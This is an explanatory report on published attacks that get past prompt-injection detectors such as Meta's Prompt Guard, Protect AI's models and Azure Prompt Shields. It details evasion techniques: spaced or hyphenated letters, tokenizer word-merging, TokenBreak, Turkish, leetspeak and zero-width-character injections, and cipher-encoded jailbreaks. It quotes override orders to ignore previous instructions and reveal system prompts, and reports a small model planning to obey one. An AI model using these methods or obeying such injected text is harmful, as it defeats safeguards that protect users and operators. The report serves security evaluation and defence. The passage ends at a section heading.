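# Published adaptive attacks on commercial and open prompt injection classifiers

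## Prompt injection detectors and how an attack on one is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. This works because the model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as a single string, and nothing in the string reliably marks where the instructions end. In an example from *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a model to summarise product reviews. One review ends with an instruction to call the product very bad, and the model does so in its summary. An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can also send email, open files or run code on the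 user's behalf.

A prompt injection detector is a classifier that labels text as containing a prompt injection or not. It sits in front of a language model, called the protected model, which receives only the text the detector lets through. Companies sell detectors, and research groups give them away. Since 2024, researchers have published attacks designed to get past particular detectors. Their success rates range from a few per cent to 100%, partly because the teams counted different things.

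### Injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the person typing to the model writes the hostile instruction. In an indirect injection, a third party plants it in a web page, an email or a shared document, and the person typing is the victim. Jailbreaking is in principle different from both. *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the description Meta published with its first detector in July 2024, defines a jailbreak as an instruction meant to override a model's built-in safety features, and an injection as an exploit of the mixing of untrusted text into what the model reads. A jailbreaker wants the model to break its maker's rules, while someone who injects a prompt wants the model to work for him, and the task can be innocent in itself, such as forwarding an email.

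The products do not follow this distinction. Microsoft's Prompt Shields separates "user prompt attacks" from "document attacks". Microsoft formerly called detection of the first type "Jailbreak risk detection" and still returns a verdict in a field named "jailbreak", although the category includes attempts to make the model disregard its system rules, which many researchers would call direct injection. Meta gave Prompt Guard 1 separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, then dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's description, Meta had found the goal of detecting injections "too broad to be useful", and version 2 flags a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions.

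That change affects what counts as a miss. Meta's example of an injection in 2024 was a friendly aside asking the model to recommend one product over all others. Such a request doesn't override any instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 could let it through and still work as Meta designed it. Protect AI, a security company, sets a different scope for its second detector, and warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that the detector does not catch jailbreaks and handles only English. Tests also differ in how they separate injections from jailbreaks. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested the two separately and left Protect AI's second detector out of the jailbreak test, but merged Prompt Guard 1's two attack labels into one.

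### From text to verdict

Most detectors whose construction is public are small encoder models of the BERT family, named after a language model that Google released in 2018. A tokenizer first splits the text into units called tokens. The encoder converts the tokens into numbers that represent the text's content, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The surrounding software flags the text if the score reaches a set threshold. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

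Developers build a detector by fine-tuning, which means further training an encoder on labelled examples after it has learned from general text. Few developers publish their examples, so Li and Liu (2024) had to assemble their own for *InjecGuard*, ending with 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. They added 435 generated samples to cover formats that attackers favour but that were rare in the public data, such as spreadsheet files.

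These encoders are appealing because they are small. Meta describes Prompt Guard 1 as light enough to run before every call to a language model, without special hardware. But the encoders can process only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. Protect AI's sample code for its second detector cuts the text off at 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it unchanged leaves the rest of a long document unscanned.

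Detectors trained on labelled examples also learn shortcuts, such as treating certain words as signs of an attack. Li and Liu assembled 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The four open detectors they tried, including Prompt Guard 1 and Protect AI's second model, each classified at most 60% of these sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Protect AI's model flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. A detector that relies this heavily on particular words presumably also has trouble detecting attacks that avoid them.

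### What the threshold trades

A detector gives each text x a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold t. Its output D(x) is 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, which is the average of D(x) over a set of such texts. The evasion rate, which Jia and colleagues call the false negative rate, is the share of attack texts that the detector labels harmless, which is the average of 1 − D(x) over a set of attacks. Raising t never increases the false positive rate or decreases the evasion rate, so changing t cannot improve both.

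The size of the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms depends on the detector and the data. Meta reported that Prompt Guard 1 caught 97.5% of attacks and flagged 3.9% of harmless texts on a jailbreak dataset held out of training. It said that developers who found a false alarm rate of 3 to 5% too high could raise the threshold or retrain the model. In the model card that hipocap copied, Meta used a different, private benchmark and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. At that setting, Prompt Guard 1 caught 21.2% of attacks, and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%. Because the benchmarks differ, the threshold alone does not explain version 1's fall from 97.5% to 21.2%.

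The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common summary figure that doesn't show these differences. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so it measures how well a detector ranks texts, but not how well it performs at the threshold it uses to flag them. On Meta's private benchmark, the AUC was 0.987 for version 1 and 0.998 for version 2, which looks like a minor improvement. Jia and colleagues found a starker case. On one of their two benchmarks, Prompt Guard 1 had an AUC of 0.92 and missed no attacks, but it flagged nearly everything, with a false positive rate of 89%.

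Even a small false positive rate matters because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 messages in 10,000 carry an injection. A detector that catches all ten, with a false positive rate of 1%, raises about 110 alarms, of which 100 are false. Developers therefore raise the detection threshold. Meta's sample code picks whichever of two labels scores higher, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version retrained for documents retrieved by a search step, uses 0.9808 to keep false positives at or below 2% on its development data. A threshold chosen on one dataset may not keep false positives low on another. NeuralTrust reports that its *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), which is unrelated to Llama Prompt Guard, has false positive rates of 33.9% on Li and Liu's sentences and 83.4% on another outside dataset, and tells users to recalibrate it on their own traffic.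 An evasion rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold, since a detector can reach zero evasion by flagging everything.

### The detectors and their owners

| Detector | Maker | Weights | Size and base model | Present owner and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | Microsoft | Closed | Undisclosed | Microsoft; hosted service |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta | Open | 86M parameters, plus 192M for word embeddings; mDeBERTa-v3-base | Meta; superseded |
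| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | Open | 86M (mDeBERTa-base) or 22M (DeBERTa-xsmall) | Meta; current version |
| Protect AI v1 | Laiyer AI, then Protect AI | Open | 184M; DeBERTa-v3-base | Palo Alto Networks; unmaintained |
| Protect AI v2 | Protect AI | Open | 184M; DeBERTa-v3-base | Palo Alto Networks; unmaintained |
| Lakera Guard | Lakera | Closed | Undisclosed | Check Point; hosted service |
| Model Armor | Google | Closed | Undisclosed | Google; hosted service |
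| PIGuard, formerly InjecGuard | Li and Liu | Open | 184M; DeBERTa-v3-base | Academic project; free licence |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their trained values are usually called weights. DeBERTa is Microsoft's refinement of BERT, and mDeBERTa is its multilingual version. Five of the eight rows therefore describe detectors built on closely related encoders, which is some reason to expect that a weakness in one will also appear in another.

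Several of these products have changed owners or are no longer maintained. Laiyer AI's *Announcing LLM Guard 0.3.3 Release* introduced what became Protect AI's first detector. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. Cankurt (*LLM Guard*) records that by October 2026 Protect AI had archived the toolkit that used these detectors and declared its published models unmaintained. Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera in September 2025 and has since completed the deal. PIGuard has only changed its name, which leolee99 (*PIGuard*) attributes to licensing issues.

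Meta tells developers to move from Prompt Guard 1 to version 2, which has a tokenizer altered to resist attacks that insert spaces. Many developers may still use the old model, *Prompt Guard 86M*, whose page showed about 4.5 million downloads, so attacks on it can still matter.

### Static tests, adaptive attacks and what the attacker can see

A static test runs a fixed set of attack texts, written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack against the particular defence it faces. Most published benchmarks are static. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier benchmarks and classified them all as static.

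In their own adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the injected text using ten strategies, such as presenting it as an author's note, and submits the results. If the defence detects a text, the model makes the next version stealthier. If the text gets through but the protected model ignores it, the next version is more forceful. When the response gives no clear signal, the rewriting model infers a likely cause of the failure and tries again.

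A detector can miss far more adaptive attacks than standard ones. Jia and colleagues tested Attention Tracker, a detector that monitors where a language model directs its attention while reading. It missed none of the standard attacks on one benchmark and 69% on a harder one. When the researchers used an automated search to choose the tokens placed just before the injected prompt, those rates rose to 66% and 100%. Letting the search also change the wording of the injected instruction raised the rate on the first benchmark to 96%. The samples were small, about 50 and 25 cases, and the search had full access to both the detector and the model.

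Access comes in three levels:

- **White-box access:** the attacker holds the detector's weights and can compute anything from them, including which change of token would lower the score fastest.
- **Score access:** the attacker sees the confidence score for each text submitted, and so can tell whether an edit helped even when the verdict stays the same.
- **Label-only access:** the attacker sees only whether the detector flagged the text.

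Anyone can have white-box access to Prompt Guard, and Meta warned at its release that attackers would use that access. Azure Prompt Shields return true or false. Published papers use the access terms more loosely than this list does. Hackett and colleagues call any detector that reveals its scores "white-box", and they assume that the attacker can make unlimited queries, which a commercial service might not allow. An attacker can also study an open detector and use the findings against a closed one, as Hackett and colleagues did against Azure.

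### Getting past the detector is half the attack

An attacker gains nothing from a text that slips through and then has no effect. The end-to-end success rate is the share of attacks that pass the detector and also make the protected model do what the attacker wants. It has two factors:

P(success) = P(passes detector) × P(model obeys, given that it passed)

In a hypothetical attack, if 70% of the attacker's texts pass the detector and the protected model follows the instructions in 40% of those, the attack succeeds 28% of the time. In a second attack, the attacker reaches the same 70% evasion rate by heavily disguising the texts, with letters swapped or words scrambled. If the disguise also confuses the protected model, so that it follows the instructions in only 10% of the texts that pass, the attack succeeds 7% of the time.

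The formula is exact only if both rates are measured on the same texts. Multiplying one team's evasion rate by another team's obedience rate will usually give a misleading result, because the texts that pass a detector are not a random sample of all attacks and may well be the milder ones.

Sources disagree on whether disguising an attack makes the model much less likely to comply with it. Meta argued in 2024 that an imperfect detector still helps, because an attack must get past both the detector and the model behind it, and that the elaborate prompts that defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier to detect. Hackett and colleagues point out that large language models can read encoded and altered text, so they may still follow an instruction that a small detector cannot parse. A detector and the model it protects may also use different tokenizers, and so receive the same characters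 in different pieces. Jia and colleagues searched for attacks using an objective with one term for evading the detector and another for getting the wanted response from the model. Every text that evaded Attention Tracker also made the model comply. The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, but the result shows that better evasion need not reduce compliance.

Papers often report one of two quantities as the "attack success rate". Geng and colleagues count a success when the response completes the injected task, while Hackett and colleagues count one when the detector labels an altered text harmless. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) also counts any text that passes the filter, so all ten types of attack score 100% when there is no filter, whether or not the model followed the injected instructions. Evasion rates also need a baseline, because a detector that misses a tenth of undisguised attacks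 has an evasion rate of 10% before the attacker disguises anything.

### Many tries

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, the chance passes 50% at fourteen attempts and reaches about 92% at fifty. With the 7% success rate from the invented example, the chance over fifty attempts is 97%.

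Real attempts are seldom independent. A detector with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time, so the attacker has to vary the text, and fifty variants of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. Repeated attempts are also easier to notice, and Meta lists identifying repeat attackers among Prompt Guard's uses. The 92% is best read as a warning that many attackers may succeed even when few attempts do.

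By the same arithmetic, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of segments in a document. A document of 10,000 tokens makes about twenty segments of 512. If each segment has a 1% false positive rate, again assuming independence, a harmless document has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

### Who publishes the attacks

Three groups do most of this work, and each has a stake in the results. University researchers can publish papers about the defences they break, and some have defences of their own. Five of the six researchers on Jia and colleagues' evaluation also designed DataSentinel, a rival detector, and their case studies covered Prompt Guard 1 and Attention Tracker but not DataSentinel. Li and Liu introduced a benchmark and a detector in the same paper, and their detector outperformed the best existing one by 30.8%.

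Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published attacks on detectors, and their employers sell the models that detectors protect. Meta makes detectors and compares them with those of other developers. It ran its own trial on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office-type tasks with tools while some of the data it reads contains injections. Meta reported that its larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%, at a 3% loss of utility. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the guarded system still completes.

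Security firms are also involved in measuring detectors. Hackett and three of his four co-authors work at both Lancaster University and Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems. A high evasion rate for Microsoft's filter is good advertising for such a company. Lakera published PINT, a benchmark that Li and Liu used to grade several detectors, including Lakera's own. Lakera's new owner, Check Point, sells protection and attack testing together (*Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation*). In *Azure Prompt Shields guardrail*, Mozilla.ai warns developers that hosted detectors have known gaps under adaptive attack, and links to the paper by Hackett and colleagues as evidence.

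These interests don't make the numbers false, and an attack is easier to check than a defence because anyone with the texts and the detector can rerun it, at least until the vendor changes the detector. A team's interests have more effect on its choices, such as whether it reports its best technique or the average, whether it measures evasion or end-to-end success, and whether it sets a threshold that a customer would use. Vendors' own figures tend to favour the detector. Protect AI reported 99.93% accuracy for its second detector on its evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training, but both were static tests.

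## Attacks on Meta Prompt Guard before and after its repair

Meta released Prompt Guard 1 in July 2024 alongside its Llama 3.1 language models. Later that month, the security researcher Aman Priyanshu found a way to bypass it that anyone could use, which Robust Intelligence published in *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024). The finding led Meta to redesign the detector, but other researchers then found ways to bypass the new design too.

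### Letters that training had barely touched

Prompt Guard 1 is a fine-tuned copy of Microsoft's mDeBERTa, and both sets of weights are public, so anyone can compare them. Robust Intelligence compared the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a model substitutes for each token before it does anything else. For every token the two models share, the company calculated the mean absolute error:

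MAE = (1/d) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here a is the token's embedding in Prompt Guard, b is its embedding in mDeBERTa, and d is the number of entries in each. A high value means that Meta's training changed the token's embedding a lot.

Words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" had changed most. "Poem" comes from a well-known attack in which asking ChatGPT to repeat the word forever made it output pieces of its training data. Single English letters, emojis and special characters had hardly changed. Robust Intelligence inferred that Prompt Guard had learned little about text broken into letters. To test this, the company put spaces between the characters of each prompt and removed the punctuation. Prompt Guard had flagged all 450 prompts in their normal form but flagged only one after the change, an evasion rate of 99.8%.

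The embeddings are better evidence of the problem than an explanation of it. Their average change across all shared tokens was below 0.0003, so most of what Prompt Guard learned probably lies in the layers above them. An embedding changes mainly when its token appears in the training texts, so the hardly changed embeddings of single letters suggest that Meta's training data contained few attacks spelled out letter by letter.

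Robust Intelligence needed white-box access to find the weakness, but attackers can exploit it without any access to the detector, because they apply the same mechanical edit to any text. Many other attacks on classifiers have to be worked out separately for each text, often with thousands of queries.

### What the 100% baseline measured

The 450 prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. Robust Intelligence called them "harmful intent prompt injections", but asking a chatbot for something dangerous isn't prompt injection.

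Prompt Guard probably flagged all 450 requests largely because its injection label was so broad. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* divides the prompts into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, and adds that the detector classified a bare question about making a bomb as an injection. These figures most likely reflect Prompt Guard's own labels, since the benchmark has no such division. Meta defined an injection as any content that appears to contain out-of-place commands or instructions directed at a language model. It recommended that label for third-party material such as web pages, where developers don't expect instructions. For messages from users, who are supposed to give instructions, it recommended filtering on the jailbreak label only. If the 433 and 17 are Prompt Guard's labels, a chatbot configured as Meta advised would have blocked 17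 of the 450 requests, or about 4%, even without the inserted spaces.

Robust Intelligence also reported no results for harmless prompts, so the perfect score may only mean that the detector flagged almost any instruction. This is plausible because Jia and colleagues measured an 89% false positive rate for Prompt Guard 1 on one of their benchmarks.

The 100% score is therefore poor evidence that Prompt Guard 1 was good at detecting attacks. The fall to 0.2% is still strong evidence that spacing defeats the detector, because the edit reversed 449 of 450 verdicts, whatever had caused them. If anything, the fall is more striking because the detector flagged text so readily.

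The experiment tested only the detector, and Robust Intelligence published no end-to-end success rate. The company stated that language models understand spaced-out text. According to SC Media, the researchers showed this by giving ChatGPT and Claude a spaced-out order to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. Both models understood the order but refused it, though a less well-trained model might have complied. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies the flaw as a hazard because no one had reported actual harm.

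### How Meta changed the detector

Robust Intelligence told Meta about the flaw, suggested countermeasures and opened a public report on GitHub. When Robust Intelligence published its post on 29 July 2024, Meta had acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. Cisco, which has since absorbed Robust Intelligence, hosts a later version of the post, which was changed to say that Meta "acknowledged the issue and fixed it" but does not describe the fix. Meta documented a relevant change on 29 April 2025, when its *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced Prompt Guard 2.

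The redesign includes a new tokenizer, which Meta describes as resistant to inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, examined the tokenizer's configuration file. Before splitting a text, the tokenizer reduces each run of spaces to a single space, converts variant characters, such as full-width letters, to their standard forms, and then deletes the remaining spaces. A word typed normally and the same word typed with gaps between its letters become identical strings, so the detector must give them the same score. This blocks the 2024 attack, at least when the letters are separated by ordinary spaces.

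The other part concerns training. For each text, a classifier like this produces one raw number per label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, keeps rewarding the classifier for widening the gap between the right label and the wrong one. Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy, an idea it took from a paper entitled *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. For a text x with logits f₁(x) and f₂(x), the standard definition is

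E(x) = −log(exp f₁(x) + exp f₂(x))

A large logit for either label makes the energy strongly negative. Suppose a harmless text gets a logit of 2 for "benign" and −2 for "malicious". The classifier then gives it a 98% probability of being benign, and its energy is about −2. With logits of 10 and −10, the probability is almost exactly 100% and the energy is −10. The classifier labels the text benign in both cases, but the cross-entropy loss is lower in the second, and a classifier can produce such large logits by memorising its harmless training examples. Meta's penalty applies to harmless texts with large negative energy, so memorising them lowers the total loss much less.

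Meta credits this loss function with the improvement at low false positive rates. In the model card that hipocap copied, Meta explains that texts similar to known injections now reliably get the highest scores, even in data unlike the training set. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it may also miss attacks disguised in unfamiliar ways, which would presumably score low because they don't resemble known attacks.

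### Meta's case for an imperfect detector

Meta's descriptions of both versions list adaptive attacks as a limitation. Its main argument for using the detector anyway is that many attackers are not determined. Meta wrote in 2024 that less motivated attackers use common phrases that are easy to detect. A developer can also use the scores to decide which inputs to investigate, and then train a better detector on the suspicious ones.

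Meta also expects developers to use other defences. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Guard 2 as one of three components in a package that Meta uses in production. The second, still experimental, inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted it from its task. The third scans code written by the model for security flaws.

Copying an attack takes far less effort than inventing one, which weakens Meta's argument about unmotivated attackers. After Robust Intelligence published its method with a few lines of Python, an attacker with no particular skill or patience could use it against any application that relied on Prompt Guard 1. The argument therefore depends on how quickly Meta repairs a published weakness and how quickly developers install the repair. The new tokenizer took nine months, and Meta was still hosting Prompt Guard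 1 in 2026.

### When removing spaces creates new words

Deleting the spaces solved one problem but created another, because the tokenizer now has to infer where words begin and end. Prompt Guard 2 uses a Unigram tokenizer, which scores each vocabulary entry by the logarithm of its estimated probability. The tokenizer splits the string into the sequence of entries with the highest total score.

Removing the space from the harmless phrase "now here" can change what the classifier reads. With invented scores of −8 each for "now" and "here" and −11 for "nowhere", the tokenizer can split the joined string into two words for a total of −16 or keep it whole for −11. It chooses the higher total, so the classifier receives "nowhere", a word the writer never used.

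The protected model usually receives the words as written. Chester, of the security company SpecterOps, sampled common open models and found that most, including DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2, Phi 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text. Qwen's tokenizer first splits the text at word boundaries and never merges across them, so "Now here" remains two words.

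An attacker can exploit the mismatch by placing chosen text next to the words that most influence the detector's verdict. The detector's tokenizer merges letters from the added text with those words, so the tokens that would reveal the injection disappear. The protected model still processes the text as an instruction with some odd words in it. Chester identified the influential words with a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to a verdict. For a typical injection, "previous" and "instruction" contributed heavily. A short script then tried every vocabulary entry in front of a chosen word and listed those that broke the word up. The detector gave one text made this way an 82% probability of being safe, and another 99%.

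Chester had first tried a cruder attack, putting hyphens inside a few key words. Prompt Guard 2 rated the original text 99.7% likely to be malicious and the hyphenated version 98.9% likely to be safe. Meta's tokenizer strips spaces but leaves hyphens in place, so this attack is close to the 2024 one with a different separator.

The method requires the detector's vocabulary, and the search for influential tokens also requires its weights. Both are public. The attacker doesn't need special access to the protected model, unlike in earlier work at UCLA on "adversarial tokenization", where the attacker supplies tokens directly, which someone typing into a web form can't do because they control only the characters.

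Chester treats whether the protected model obeys the injected text as half of the problem. He tried the hyphenated text on OpenAI's o3 and concluded that a model of that size can easily reconstruct the words. But he doubted that anyone would put Prompt Guard in front of o3, which resists attacks better than the smaller models that companies run on their own machines. For the merged-word method he used a smaller model, Qwen 2.5. Its visible reasoning described the text as an order to disregard earlier instructions and included a plan to comply. The order was a harmless one to answer in leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits.

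Chester's demonstrations are evidence that a single text can pass the detector and still work on the model behind it. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because he reports selected examples and doesn't say how many attempts failed. He also states that he has no formula for texts that protected models will always accept and understand.

### Which tokenizers are vulnerable

Nine days after Chester's post, researchers at HiddenLayer, another AI security company, published a finding that seems to contradict it. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, got past text classifiers by adding letters to selected words. People and language models could still understand the altered words, but the classifiers no longer recognised them. The attack worked on classifiers with byte-pair encoding or WordPiece, which the original BERT used, but not on those with Unigram.

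A tokenizer normally comes with the base model, so an attacker who knows a detector's model family can predict whether TokenBreak will work on it. Prompt Guard 2 uses a Unigram tokenizer, so by this reasoning it should be safe from TokenBreak.

The two results are compatible because the edits differ. If "table" is changed to "xtable", WordPiece and byte-pair encoding can both lose the original word, because WordPiece takes the longest piece it can find from the left and byte-pair encoding merges pairs in a fixed order. Unigram compares ways of splitting the whole string, so it will often separate the stray "x" and recover "table". Chester's edit defeats this comparison by supplying neighbouring letters that make a wrong split score higher than the right one. Word boundaries would normally limit such merging, but Prompt Guard 2 deletes them.

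Unigram tokenization makes a detector resistant to TokenBreak, but not to manipulated text in general. A developer who chose Prompt Guard 2 because of the HiddenLayer result would still be exposed to the merged-word attack.

### Trendyol's test and the question of Turkish

Trendyol, one of Turkey's largest online retailers, ran the best-known test by a prospective user when it was considering language models for its internal developer tools. Its application security team tried 100 injection texts on LlamaFirewall. Half got through, according to Cyber Security News' *Meta’s Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability*.

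One of the successful texts in Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025) was in Turkish. In the paper's translation, it told the model to ignore the instructions above and then translate a sentence into French. Another gave the same kind of order in leetspeak, and the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 assigned it a negligible score. A third used invisible Unicode characters to hide an instruction inside a question about the capital of France.

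Meta had not evaluated the detector in Turkish. For both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, it lists the evaluated languages as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It also describes the 86M version as trained to detect "both English and non-English" attacks, without naming the languages, so a Turkish developer could reasonably have expected some protection, although Meta had published no evidence of any. An attacker can use any language that the protected model understands, and large language models understand many more than eight.

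Prompt Guard 2 is a trained classifier with no list of forbidden phrases, so Cyber Security News is wrong, taken literally, to conclude that the firewall relies largely on English keywords and exact pattern matches. The classifier could still behave much like a keyword filter if its training data contained few attacks in Turkish or leetspeak. The effect of the invisible characters is easier to explain, because Meta's tokenizer deletes ordinary spaces but the standard Unicode conversion it applies leaves zero-width spaces in place.

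The 50% figure is hard to compare with other results because neither account breaks down the 100 texts by technique or gives the share that would have passed without any disguise. If the team included many texts of a type it already knew to work, that alone would make the rate high. Cyber Security News reports that a language model followed the hidden instruction in the invisible-character test, but doesn't name the model or give a rate.

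Trendyol reported the Turkish and disguised texts to Meta on 5 May 2025. Meta reviewed the report and closed it on 3 June as "informative", without paying a bounty. Bug bounty programs commonly use that status for reports that contain useful information but don't call for a specific fix. The decision is consistent with Meta's position that adaptive attacks are a known limitation of the detector, but less consistent with the model card, where Meta invites people to report weaknesses and promises to look into improvements for future versions. Trendyol also reported the invisible-character problem to Google, which closed that report as a duplicate.

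### Encoded jailbreaks against both versions

Of these studies, only *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the old and new versions of Prompt Guard against the same attacks. It studied jailbreaks, so its results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection, showing how the detectors respond to disguised text.

The study starts from a theorem by Ball and colleagues that relies on time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that can be read only after a set number of computing steps done one after another. If such puzzles exist, an attacker can write prompts that look innocent to any filter running much faster than the model it protects, while the model has time to solve the puzzle and find the harmful instruction. The proof uses a specially constructed model with a built-in decoder, and Fairoze and colleagues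 wanted to know whether ordinary chatbots have a similar weakness.

The researchers replaced the puzzle with simple encodings. In the "timed-release" version, a substitution cipher disguises a known jailbreak, and the user asks the model to decode it and then respond to the result. In the "spaced-release" version, a wordy description replaces each character, so the text grows far beyond the few hundred words a small detector can process at once. A substitution cipher offers no mathematical guarantee, and a filter could learn to decode any particular one with little computation. The researchers reply that an attacker can always switch to another encoding.

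The timed-release attack obtained all 12 kinds of harmful content that the team requested on the public chat services Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and 11 of the 12 on Mistral's. Without the cipher, the same jailbreaks never worked on Gemini or DeepSeek, but they succeeded 92% of the time on Grok and Mistral's service, so the cipher added little there. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack, often by removing harmful text after the model had begun to produce it. These results are not a test of Prompt Guard, because the companies don't disclose the details of their filters.

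The comparison of detectors was a separate experiment with no protected model behind them. Fairoze and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests with 40 jailbreak templates, which gave 4,000 prompts for each attack type, and recorded the average score that each detector assigned. On an ordinary benchmark of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, version 2 was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.853 for the 86M model and 0.855 for the 22M model, against 0.831 for version 1. On the encoded attacks it was much worse:

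| Mean score, from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious) | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Request with a known jailbreak template | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Earlier type of encoding attack | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Timed-release | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Spaced-release | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Best threshold on the benchmark | 0.9999 | 0.9982 | 0.9960 |

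These mean scores set upper limits on the detection rates. If a share p of the texts score at least t, the mean is at least p × t, so p can't exceed the mean divided by t. At 0.9982, the benchmark's best threshold for the 86M model, the evasion rate was therefore at least about 98% for the earlier encoding attack, 79% for timed-release and 88% for spaced-release. At a threshold of 0.5, at least 58% of the timed-release prompts still got past the model.

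Version 1 is harder to judge. At a threshold of 0.5, it must have caught at least 98% of the timed-release prompts. But its best threshold on the benchmark was 0.9999, which suggests it also gave very high scores to many harmless prompts. At that threshold, a mean score of 0.99 is compatible with catching nearly all of the attacks or none of them. Fairoze and colleagues describe version 2's results as a severe regression, which is fair for anyone running the detectors at 0.5. But their comparison doesn't include harmless encoded texts, so it can't show whether version 1 recognised the attacks or just gave high scores to any unusual text.

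Two changes in Meta's redesign are likely reasons for the drop. Version 1's injection label was broad enough to cover a request to decode a cipher. Version 2 lacks that label and is still meant to detect explicit override attempts, but the cipher hides them. The new loss function may also have contributed, since it favours high scores for text that resembles known attacks. Fairoze and colleagues didn't test either explanation. If these explanations are right, version 2 misses encoded text partly because of the same changes that reduced its false alarms.

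One row of the table supports Meta's claim that elaborate jailbreak prompts are easier to detect. Both versions gave plain harmful requests low scores, but gave the same requests scores close to 1 when they were inside a known jailbreak template. The claim appears to be true for templates already in circulation, but it stops being true for version 2 once the attacker encodes the template.

Of the 14 detectors in the study, only DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model used as a filter, gave high scores to the two controlled-release attacks and to plain harmful requests. It took about 3.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.05 seconds for Prompt Guard 1 and 0.28 seconds for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2. Few developers would accept that delay before every message. Fairoze and colleagues recommend putting more effort into checking the model's output, where the attacker's encoding no longer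 hides the content.

Prompt Guard 2 was still the newest version in Meta's documentation in August 2026. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a February 2026 paper, examines how classifiers of malicious prompts perform on data unlike their training sets. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models, lists the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 among the systems affected by the paper's findings.

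## Altered characters and words against six detectors, including Azure Prompt Shields

*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study by Mindgard and Lancaster University researchers, tested 20 edits, including putting spaces between letters, on six detectors from five makers. Each detector missed every attack under at least one edit, and none withstood both altered characters and altered words. Spaces between letters were enough to defeat Meta's first detector. The team presented the work at *The First Workshop on LLM Security* in Vienna in August 2025.

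### The detectors and the prompts

The first four detectors were Azure Prompt Shields, Prompt Guard 1, and Protect AI's v1 and v2. The fifth was a detector from the company Vijil, built on ModernBERT, a newer encoder. The sixth, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, is a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It detects only jailbreaks, so the team left it out of the injection test. Azure returned only a label, while the other five also returned scores.

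The 476 injections came from the public dataset safe-guard-prompt-injection. Its test set holds 2,060 texts, including 650 attacks, from which the team removed the jailbreaks. A separate public collection supplied 78 jailbreaks. The injections printed in the paper are requests that a user might type, such as to write a fake news article or reveal a patient's records. None of these is inside an email or a web page, so the results are better evidence about direct injection than about indirect injection.

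### Changing the characters

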